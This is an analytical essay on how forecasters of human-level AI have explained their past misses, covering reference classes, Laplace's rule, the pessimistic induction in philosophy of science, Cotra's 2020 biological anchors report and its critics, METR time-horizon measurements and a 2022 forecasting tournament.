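Lynch's rerun is the clearest test of an explanation in any of these cases, but it did not improve weather forecasting, because meteorologists had solved the problem decades earlier. Charney's group had improved forecasts by changing the equations before trying again. Climate scientists began publishing projections for several possible emissions paths, so readers could see how much of the uncertainty came from human choices. Ford narrowed its forecast and later gave up the project.

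Under the fusion planners' explanation, Congress had to change what it was doing, rather than forecasters. The explanation may well have been true, but it gave the planners no way to produce a better date when Congress refused. The compute explanation for early AI failures has a similar weakness if forecasters only wait for faster computers. It is more useful if they also predict how fast computers will improve and check what happens at each stage.

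AI forecasters can copy the climate scientists by recording the inputs they expect separately from the results they expect. If the model uses explicit arithmetic, anyone can later replace the expected inputs with the real ones. The 2020 biological anchors model, which uses comparisons with living things to estimate how much compute advanced AI will need, can be tested this way. The test should also cover forecasts that came true, since some of them may be like Mitchell's.

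Frequent feedback may have done more to improve forecasts than good explanations did. A weather forecaster with a mistaken theory finds out within days, and would probably improve even if she explained most of her errors badly. Fusion planners had to wait twenty years to see whether they had met a deadline, and by then the budget, the machines and many of the people had changed. Forecasts of human-level AI are more like fusion forecasts in this respect, unless forecasters also predict smaller steps that they can check every few months.

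## Do old failures still count against new forecasts once they are explained?

By 1995 the date for a demonstration fusion plant had slipped so far that a sceptic could doubt the next one without knowing any physics. The sceptic would put the new forecast in a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and ask how often forecasts in that class came true. A critic of today's AI timelines uses the class of confident AI forecasts, the best-known of which failed. A defender who blames slow computers for those failures prefers the class of forecasts made with enough compute, which includes none of the failed ones.

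Defenders who use the compute explanation dismiss the whole record of failures by putting today's forecasts in a different class. But every forecast differs from earlier ones in some way, so they have to show that the difference in compute affects whether forecasts come true.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) lists conditions under which experts in many fields judge well, including quick feedback, repeated similar tasks and problems that can be split into parts. There is good reason not to count old failures against a forecaster who works under those conditions. More compute makes an optimistic forecast more likely to come true if slow computers were the obstacle, but it doesn't make the forecaster a better judge of what else could go wrong.

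Critics can also choose a reference class badly. Astral Codex Ten discusses people who argue that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee, which turned out to be safe. The blogger looked for a sensible principle behind this, such as that most technologies don't go wrong. But people make the same argument using global cooling and overpopulation, which aren't technologies, so all these cases have in common is that somebody worried and was wrong.

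### Four failures in a row

Suppose four generations of forecasters each explained why the previous generation failed, said the cause had gone away, and then failed themselves. If a fifth generation now offers its own explanation and says the cause is gone, a critic can group it with the earlier four. A new explanation doesn't set the fifth generation apart, because the earlier four had explanations too.

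Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of their chances. It assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of failing, and that before the first attempt every value of that chance is equally likely. If *f* of the first *n* attempts failed, then

chance that the next attempt fails = (f + 1) / (n + 2)

Four failures in four attempts give 5/6, or about 83%.

With so few cases, the starting assumption matters a lot. If a reader started out as confident as if she had seen eight forecasts succeed, the rule would give a (4 + 1) / (12 + 2), or about 36%, chance of another failure. The result also depends on how she counts failures. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 failed forecasts of human-level AI. If she counts them separately, the rule gives 16/17, or about 94%. But many early forecasters knew one another, used similar computers and made similar assumptions. If she therefore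 counts all 15 as one failure, the rule gives 2/3.

The fifth generation may also really be different. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the old record applies to them, and that otherwise she knows nothing about their chances. The probability of failure is then

0.5 × 5/6 + 0.5 × 1/2 ≈ 67%

Even if she were certain that the old record was irrelevant, the probability would fall only to 50%, where the rule started. She would need other evidence to lower it further.

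A defender may object that the attempts are connected, because each generation learns from the last. Suppose that there are between zero and five obstacles to AI, with each number equally likely, and that a forecast fails if any obstacle remains. Each failure reveals one obstacle, which the next generation removes. After four failures, there must have been either four obstacles, in which case none is left, or five, in which case one is left. The fifth forecast therefore has a 1/2 chance of failing. The table compares this with Laplace's rule, assuming that every earlier attempt failed:

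| Attempt | Chance of failure under Laplace's rule | Chance of failure with at most five obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Second | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Third | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Fourth | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| Fifth | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The same four failures make a fifth more likely in one column and less likely in the other. But the improvement depends on the limit of five. Suppose instead that the reader sets no limit, and thinks there is a 1 in 2 chance of at least one obstacle, a 1 in 3 chance of at least two, a 1 in 4 chance of at least three, and so on. Four failures show that there were at least four obstacles, which had a probability of 1/5. The fifth forecast fails if there were at least five, which had a probability of 1/6. Its chance of failing is

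(1/6) / (1/5) = 5/6

This answer is the same as Laplace's, even though each generation removed a real obstacle. Removing obstacles is encouraging only if we have reason to think few remain.

For AI, this means that a forecaster who points to faster computers also has to say why the list of obstacles is nearly finished. Armstrong and Sotala similarly distinguish "grind", which is progress through steady work and money, from insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind, such as when a video game will be released. Predicting when someone will have a new idea is much harder, especially if nobody knows what the idea is. Anyone who argues that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed is assuming that the whole problem is grind. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often left out the step of showing that no new insights were needed.

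### Has this happened four times in AI?

The four generations are invented, and the real record has fewer. According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. In 1984, near the height of enthusiasm for expert systems, senior researchers held a panel to warn that expectations were again too high. Drew McDermott, who moderated it, talked about preventing an "AI winter". The boom soon collapsed, so these researchers had learned from the old failures and made a better forecast.

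A critic could count Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan from 1981 to build intelligent computers, as a failure by people who should have known the history. Moravec did explain his predecessors' failures, but his hardware forecast has held up well, and his deadline of 2030 has not arrived. Under Laplace's rule, one clear repeat would put the chance of another failure at 2/3, and two would put it at 3/4. A narrower class, forecasts that compare computers with brains, might suit the critic better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, accuses the people who make such forecasts of repeating a single mistake.

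Until human-level AI arrives, every forecast of it whose date has passed will have failed, whatever method produced it. A class made up only of such forecasts would therefore have just as bad a record the day before human-level AI arrived. The failures are still evidence, because it could have arrived sooner and didn't, but the lack of any success adds nothing to that evidence.

Forecasts of smaller steps toward advanced AI can be checked along the way, and their record is more mixed. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 experts when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that their errors were small and that only one result fell outside their 90% ranges. They had been too confident that AI would soon beat people at the video game Angry Birds. However, a second survey tempered the writer's admiration for the experts. Missed forecasts also include some that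 underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that a well-known 2020 forecast put advanced AI about twenty years too late.

### Do new forecasts look like the old failures?

Armstrong and Sotala tried to show that recent AI forecasters still belonged in the same class as those who had failed. They reduced each forecast in their database to a single date and compared how many years away the forecasts put AI. Of 62 expert forecasts, 34% put it between 16 and 25 years away, as did 39% of 33 non-expert forecasts. They then plotted the 15 failed forecasts, saw an "uncanny similarity" to both groups, and concluded that recent forecasts might well suffer from the same errors.

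The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column recording how each person reached a forecast. One of its labels, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Good and Moravec therefore appeared in both groups. Darrach, the *Life* journalist who attributed a forecast to Minsky, counted as an expert, while Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, did not. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the error in a post of the same title and pointed out that Grace had found it because the data were public.

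Grace did not have time to classify every forecaster as an expert or a non-expert. Her best substitute was an existing division of them into four groups, and Armstrong calculated how far ahead each group's predictions were. In the table below, AGI (artificial general intelligence) researchers are those who work specifically on human-level AI.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
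|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups look quite different, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. This difference doesn't show that the experts were more accurate. AGI researchers may expect AI soon because optimists choose that career, and AI Impacts considers this one of the few biases in AI forecasting that are likely to be substantial.

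The error did not directly affect the comparison with failed forecasts. The two mislabelled groups together made up the whole database, so if the failures resembled both groups, they also resembled the database. But the comparison was weak for other reasons, because the 15 failures were themselves part of the database and, as AI Impacts pointed out, forecasts that have already failed are mostly short-range.

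People's habit of putting AI about twenty years away looks damning, because it suggests that they ignore what has happened since the last forecast. AI Impacts notes that a reasonable person's forecast could also stay the same distance away as time passes. For example, someone who always thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in the next year, if it hasn't already, should expect a median wait of about 23 years:

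0.97^23 ≈ 0.50

She would give the same answer in 1970 and 2000 even with no bias towards round or convenient dates. But to keep the 3% unchanged, she would have to think that thirty years of faster computers and missed forecasts were irrelevant, or that their effects exactly cancelled out. A defender of the compute explanation can't say that, because the explanation implies that AI should have become much more likely as computers improved.

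### The same argument about scientific theories

Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about whether past failures count against today's theories. Scientific realists believe that successful theories are probably close to the truth, since their success would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied with a list of theories that had worked well but turned out to be wrong, including the theories that heat is a fluid called caloric and that light travels through an ether. He guessed that for every successful past theory whose central objects exist, there were half a dozen whose objects don't. Many philosophers have concluded from this that today's theories are probably false too, an argument known as the pessimistic induction.

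Critics object that Laudan hand-picked his examples. To avoid this, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a collection of 124, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*. Scientists still accepted 72% of them and had abandoned only 15%. But some of the accepted theories may be false in ways nobody has discovered yet. AI forecasts with distant dates raise the same difficulty, because it is too early for them to have failed.

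Other realists say modern science is different. Fahrbach (2009), in *How the Growth of Science Ended Theory Change*, argues that science has grown so fast that the refuted theories come from a small, unrepresentative share of all research. If the amount of research doubles every twenty years, about 94% of it dates from the last eighty years, and few of the best theories from that period have been refuted.

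But scientists could have said this at any time during the growth. In 1890 or 1950, they could have pointed out that most research was recent and that most recent theories had survived. Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, calls this kind of argument a tacit appeal to epistemic privilege, an assumption that people today are better placed to know the truth than their predecessors were. The encyclopedia answers that the same claim can be better justified at one time than at another. Einstein's theory of gravity has far better evidence than Aristotle's crystal spheres had, so it is less likely to be rejected as they were.

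The parallel with AI is close. If the world's computing power doubles every year, about half of all the computing ever done took place in the last year. Forecasters in any decade can therefore say that they have far more compute than the people who failed, so having more compute can't by itself justify a new reference class. The claim that computers have become fast enough is stronger, because they can cross a fixed threshold only once. If the threshold is right, earlier forecasters could not truthfully have made this claim. But Moravec kept raising his estimate of the threshold, and McCarthy thought computers had already passed it.

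Laudan also criticised realists who said that their view applied only to "mature" sciences. Some of them defined a mature science as one in which new theories preserve the old ones as special cases, so no science whose theories had been overthrown could count against them. A defender of AI forecasts would make the same mistake if she counted only forecasts made when there was "enough compute" and defined that as however much there is when AI arrives, because her definition would exclude every missed forecast.

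### Which parts survived?

Realists such as Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos argue that scientists kept the parts of old theories that were responsible for their success and discarded parts that didn't contribute to it. In the nineteenth century, for example, Augustin Fresnel derived equations for how light reflects, using a theory in which light was a vibration of the ether. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept the equations.

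Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, objects that realists can tell which parts of a past theory mattered only because they know which ones survived. He asks for a test that scientists could have used at the time, and shows that some of the best scientists would have failed it. James Clerk Maxwell, whose theory of electromagnetism physicists still use, insisted that energy could not travel between two bodies without a material medium to carry it. August Weismann argued in 1892 that cells in different parts of the body must contain different hereditary material, since otherwise they could not develop differently. Both men were wrong about something they thought their theories required. Scientists today may be equally wrong about which parts of their own theories are essential.

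Psillos replies that people can sometimes identify the source of a theory's success without relying on its successor. Einstein knew, independently of his own theory, that Newton's law of attraction explained most of the gradual shift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein's theory explained the rest.

Stanford's objection applies to AI forecasters who argue that the old method was sound apart from its assumptions about hardware, because it is easy to say now that the claim about compute was the important part and everything else was dispensable. The objection is weaker against Moravec than against most, because he singled out compute in advance. But he preferred other methods to neural networks, so he would not have picked the kind of program that later made the most use of that compute.

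### Where the comparison breaks down

A forecast with a deadline leaves less room for argument about whether it was right than an old scientific theory does. Philosophers can argue for decades about whether a theory was approximately true, and some realists even hold that physicists who wrote about the ether were referring to what we now call the electromagnetic field. People may disagree about what counts as human-level AI, but a forecast with a clear outcome is right or wrong once its deadline passes. This makes a long series of misses more damaging than a list of discarded theories, but forecasters can also build up a record of successes that critics can't easily dispute.

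The discarded theories Laudan listed had worked in their time; caloric theory, for example, made good predictions even though caloric doesn't exist. Scientific realists can reply that today's theories work even better. The early forecasters of human-level AI had no comparable success. Today's forecasters can use the realists' defense only if their own methods have already predicted something correctly.

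Old failures can make a particular date for human-level AI doubtful, but they also can't show that every future forecast will be wrong. If human-level AI is possible and research continues, it will eventually arrive, and a forecast made shortly beforehand may be right. This is a problem for the pessimist about AI but not for the pessimist about science, since every scientific theory could turn out to be false, however long science continues.

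The philosopher Peter Lewis made a point about theories that also helps with combining an old record and new evidence. Suppose only one theory in fifty is true, true theories always succeed, and false ones succeed 5% of the time. A successful theory then has a probability of being true of

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29

Most successful theories would be false, as Laudan said, but a theory's success would still have raised the probability that it is true from 2% to 29%. The poor record shows that true theories are rare, but it doesn't show that success is a bad test.

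The same arithmetic applies to the fifth generation of forecasters. After four failures, Laplace's rule gives their forecast a 1/6 chance of coming true, or odds of 1 to 5. Suppose they also predicted a series of earlier milestones correctly, and that forecasters on course to be right always do this while others do it only 5% of the time. Their odds then rise by a factor of 20, to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A good explanation of the old failures would not raise the odds in this way, because all four failed generations had one too.

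## What did the 2020 biological anchors forecast learn from its predecessors?

Moravec estimated how much computing power it would take to run a machine as capable as a brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted *Draft report on AI timelines*, which estimated how much it would take to train one. *Biological Anchors*, a review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, noted that the report was nominally informal but ran to 169 pages and would probably affect millions of dollars in funding.

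Cotra's median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was about 2052. Many people now think this was about twenty years too late, whereas the early forecasters' dates were too soon. They have an explanation for this error, as they do for the earlier one.

### From brains to a date

Epoch AI explains the method in a visual guide to the report. It has three steps:

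1. Estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020.
2. Project how quickly computing will get cheaper, how much developers will spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms will reduce the number of operations needed.
3. For each year, calculate the chance that developers can afford enough.

Nobody knew the number in step 1, so Cotra made six guesses from biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight:

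| Anchor | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Training a brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Training a brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Training a brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
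| Calculation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

For the brain-sized networks, the calculation is

training compute = operations per subjective second × data points × horizon length

A subjective second is the time a model needs to process as much as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. The horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. One sentence may be enough for a model that answers true-or-false questions, but a model that runs a business might need months of experience. Cotra tried horizons from one subjective second to a billion, or about 32 years, and considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

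For step 2, she assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025. If we take 2.5 years for algorithms, the number of times effective compute doubles each year is

1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, and the middle of Cotra's range for transformative AI was around 10^35. With growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year, closing that gap takes about 40 doublings, or 31 years, which gives 2051. Cotra's full model also assumed a rapid rise in spending before 2025 and limits on how far each trend could go. It gave a 10% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100.

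### "That's what the last guy said"

Yudkowsky (2021) responded in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* with an invented conversation, nearly all of which he wrote himself. In it, he argues in turn with Moravec in 1988, an anonymous forecaster in about 2006 and Open Philanthropy in 2020.

The 2006 forecaster complains that Moravec counted the computation needed to run a brain but forgot the computation needed to create one. He adds up all the computation that brains did during evolution, gets about 10^43 operations, and concludes that AI is a long way off. Open Philanthropy then objects that he counted the wrong thing, because developers can train a neural network with much less computation than evolution used to produce a brain. Open Philanthropy adds that its method is wiser than the earlier ones, and Yudkowsky replies that the previous forecaster said the same.

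Yudkowsky accepts that people can correct a mistake and reach a sound argument, and that old failures justify only limited scepticism. But he objects that all these forecasters made nearly the same mistake. He argues that how much compute AI needs depends on how much people know about building it, and they keep learning more. Biology gives a figure for only one process, which is very different from engineering. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI for the year in which computers can draw 20 watts.

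The comparison with watts is too harsh. Whitfill and colleagues found that models with nearly the same algorithms improve steadily as developers train them with more compute, so compute is a much better guide to capability than electricity. Carl Shulman similarly argued, in a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, that a forecast should use compute, labour and time but focus mostly on compute, because it has grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers has grown by only a few.

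Yudkowsky had better grounds for doubting that a single steady rate could describe algorithmic progress. If Cotra's rate were right, he argued, the methods of 2006 could have played Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players a decade later. But in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep.

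Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, posted a comparison of chess programs which shows that how much algorithms have improved depends on what people want them to do. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold, so hardware seems to have mattered more. But better programs mattered far more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old ones barely improve with extra compute.

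Yudkowsky also invoked Platt's law, a half-joking rule that any forecast puts AI thirty years away. Cotra had rounded her median to 2050, thirty years after her report. He said he had wondered which "tunable" inputs had let the model produce that number. He thought people could learn very little from the forecast about when AI would arrive. Separately, he expected AI sooner, because researchers would look for cheaper ways to build it instead of waiting until they could afford the expensive way.

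### Did Moravec really predict 2010?

In the dialogue, Moravec forecasts human-level AI for about 2010, which would be a clear miss. Christiano disputed this in the comments, quoting a passage from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* that he took to be the source. Moravec wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would have humanlike computing power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast that AI would transform the world between 2010 and 2030, with a wide margin of error.

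Another reader concluded from a heading in the book, "Human equivalence in 40 years", that Moravec had predicted human-level machines for 2028. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo then skimmed the book and thought the forty years referred to computing power on a personal computer. He found that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years, by 2038.

The 2010 date was therefore a forecast about supercomputers, and a good one by the reckoning of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which places a fast enough machine in 2008. It was a forecast of AI only if AI arrives as soon as one supercomputer is powerful enough. Moravec rejected that idea in his 1998 paper, where he expected AI only once powerful enough computers were cheap. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have changed his argument by then because 2010 had come to look less likely. That is possible,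 but the 1988 heading suggests that Moravec already had the later date in mind.

If so, Yudkowsky had much less evidence that comparisons with biology never work. The 2006 forecaster gave no date, and Ray Kurzweil, whom Yudkowsky also criticises, had predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2023. The clearest miss in the dialogue is Yudkowsky's own 1999 claim that 2020 was the most realistic date for AI that could improve itself beyond human level. He admits that he had tried the same kind of comparison.

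### An upper limit or a best guess?

Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, defended the report. He had already said in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that he found the method useful, although he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He answered Yudkowsky directly in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*.

Karnofsky treated the calculation as a rough upper limit on when transformative AI would arrive. Once developers can afford to train an enormous network by brute force, someone will probably build transformative AI either that way or more cheaply. A new method would bring the date forward, so the possibility of finding one doesn't undermine the limit. Cotra had also written that her model estimated when developers could afford enough compute, not when AI would arrive. She expected it to overstate the chance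 of AI in the near future, when developers might lack good data or face regulations, and to understate it in the long run, when they would probably have found another way.

The limit holds only if brute force would eventually work. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would stop improving at roughly the level expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought a fairly similar design would probably work. Networks have kept improving as they have grown larger, which mostly supports Karnofsky's view, though much of the recent progress came from adding reinforcement learning.

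Karnofsky called Platt's law exaggerated. His own median forecast was forty years away, and several people who used the report had medians of fifteen years or less. These differences are a good answer to the charge that the method automatically produces a forecast of thirty years, but they also show how much the result depended on each person's judgment.

Karnofsky didn't mind the comparison with Moravec either. Even if Moravec had predicted AI between 2010 and 2020, Karnofsky thought that would have been an impressive forecast for 1988, because he himself expected transformative AI around 2060 and Yudkowsky expected it sooner. But nobody knew in 2021 when AI would arrive, so Karnofsky was judging an old forecast by a newer one.

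If 2052 was an upper limit, AI arriving in 2032 would be consistent with the forecast. But Cotra also described her probabilities as a "rough central estimate", after weighing reasons why they might be too low or too high. Anyone who used 2052 as a best guess would have to explain why it was 20 years too late.

### Twenty years too late

Scott Alexander offered the explanation on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, relying on John Crox's 2025 report card for a successor to Cotra's model. Tom Davidson published that successor in 2023. It added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

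Crox compared the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson had assumed with Epoch AI's measurements. The table gives the yearly multiples as Alexander reports them, except the expected figure for raw compute, which I calculated by dividing one of the other two expected figures by the other.

| | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

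The time needed to cover twelve orders of magnitude is

years = ln(10^12) / ln(yearly multiple)

This gives 21.6 years at the expected rate and 11.7 at the measured one. Correcting only algorithmic progress, from 30% a year to 200%, gives 13.1 years. On these figures, that correction accounts for 8.5 of the 9.9 years' difference.

Growth faster than Cotra assumed accounts for only about half of the roughly twenty-year miss that Alexander was trying to explain. Her long-run assumptions implied growth of about 2.5 times a year, the same figure Crox gave for Davidson's model, and at that rate the wait from 2020 is 31 years. At the measured rate of 3.6 times a year, the wait is about nine years shorter and ends in about 2042, well before Cotra's median.

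Cotra's long-run rates for algorithmic progress and raw compute were both clearly too low, but Alexander may have attributed too much of the error to algorithms. Correcting the algorithmic rate alone cuts the wait from 31 years to 16, and correcting the compute rate alone cuts it to about 18.

### Why was the estimate of algorithmic progress so low?

Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained the leading image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the compute required had halved roughly every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year.

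She then lowered this to about 30%. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark such as image recognition, but not at transformative AI, because nobody had built it. If she had used the study's rate, the 21.6 years would have been 18. So her adjustment increased the error, but most of it came from the study.

According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the ways to do it with less compute. They had much more room to improve at the frontier of AI. Christiano's chess comparison had also suggested this.

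### Was one bad number really to blame?

This explanation has better support than most excuses for missed forecasts. Epoch AI measured algorithmic progress by comparing models, so its figure of 200% a year doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about when AI will arrive. Other researchers' figures in the recent studies discussed earlier vary, but all are about 3 times a year or more, far above Cotra's 1.3. Kaplan's figure of under 10^26 operations for most of the 2026 Claude models also fits. That is less than about 1,000 times what GPT-3 took, while raw compute growing 3.6 times a year would have reached about 2,200 times by then, so algorithms may have contributed even more than Alexander thought.

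Cotra had also warned readers that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist mainly complained that the model just assumed computer chips would keep improving, but he also drew attention to Cotra's warning and added that her forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster than she forecast, though he had two more years of data.

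Other critics expected the opposite error. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, posted in February 2022, gave about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware forecasts were too optimistic. The price of computing had recently been halving about every 3.5 years rather than every 2.5, and the post suggested similar caution about algorithms. Its corrections moved the forecast arrival of AI later. Because critics disagreed about the direction of the error, some of them were likely to look right afterwards.

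Another criticism in the same post has held up better. Cotra gave a range for the compute that AI would need but a single number for each growth rate, so her final range was too narrow. Hobbhahn said much the same. Alexander notes that the model put the chance of AI arriving as early as today's median forecast below 10%. A wider range for algorithmic progress would have raised that figure, even with the same central estimate.

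The explanation's main weakness is that nobody can yet compare the corrected forecast with what happened. When Hausfather and colleagues corrected old climate projections, they could check the results against measured temperatures. Alexander reports that the corrected model gives 2030, which he says "matches the current vibes". Those vibes are the views of other forecasters, many of whom have studied the same growth rates. If they share a mistaken estimate of how much compute AI needs, all their forecasts will be wrong.

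In Crox's calculation, the corrected growth rates alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. He also judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work of AI research, and inferred that full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 operations instead of 10^36. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two together gave late 2028. His figure of 2030 was an average over several scenarios. Crox called the lower compute requirement the more debatable of the two changes. It is a new estimate of the quantity that Yudkowsky thought nobody could know, and a different estimate would have given a different date.

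A rival explanation is that Cotra chose the later date whenever she was unsure. Alexander mentions a few smaller errors that "all shared the same direction", and Karnofsky wrote that he and Cotra both tended to adjust their forecasts towards later dates because they thought people who predict something extraordinary have the burden of proof. If caution was the problem, it may also have affected inputs that nobody has measured, including the amount of compute needed, and AI could arrive even sooner than the corrected model implies. There is no reason to expect this if algorithmic progress was the only serious mistake.

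Cotra's anchors offer a way to test the corrected model over the next decade. Starting from 10^23 operations in 2020, effective compute would reach the median for each anchor in these years:

| Anchor | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
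| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

At the measured rate, developers have already passed the human-lifetime anchor. AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so that anchor was probably too low, as Cotra suspected when she gave it a weight of only 5%.

Alexander also rules out the shortest horizons, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people much longer than a few seconds. But he conflates Cotra's horizon, which concerns feedback during training, with METR's time horizons, which concern the tasks a finished model can do. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word, with feedback at every word, may still be able to work for hours. The short-horizon anchor therefore remains open until about 2029.

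If effective compute keeps growing this fast, it will pass even the evolution anchor before 2040. Growth may slow before then, and Crox expected it to, because training runs would become too expensive. But if growth continues and transformative AI still does not exist by 2040, better estimates of algorithmic progress could not fix the model, because developers would have had more compute than almost any of its anchors required.

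## How have AI forecasters explained their misses since 2022, and did they improve?

Most of Cotra's anchors can't be tested until the 2030s, but she has also made forecasts that can be tested much sooner. In January 2026 she predicted the longest time horizon that METR, where she now works, would report at the end of the year. The best model then had a time horizon of five hours, meaning it could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra thought progress might have sped up, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 60% chance that the figure would fall between about 15 and 40.

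Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. She also warned that this estimate was very noisy, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would give about 35 hours by the end of December. That is well within Cotra's original range, so the miss she tried to explain may not have happened.

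### How far can we trust METR's measurements?

METR's time horizons are the closest thing to a common standard for recent forecasts. They depend on estimates of how long people take to do each task, which can be wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about four months of progress, so a forecast that was wrong by a year would still look wrong.

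Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI progressed from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A steady trend on METR's chart therefore doesn't show that AI's underlying ability has grown steadily.

The horizons also cover only tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks without such answers that METR tried. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. It also asked the models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. A forecaster who correctly predicted a 27-hour horizon could still be badly wrong about when AI will do a researcher's whole job.

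### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and others were experts in fields such as AI and climate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of its 172 questions. One was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to this and to the scores AI achieved on three tests:

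| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 500 under the experts', a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. But one mistaken belief about the speed of AI progress could have caused all four misses. For the Olympiad question alone, the ratio is less than 4, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

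General pessimism about new technology can't explain these errors, because both groups were too optimistic about clean energy. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The institute's review measures the AI misses carefully but doesn't explain them.

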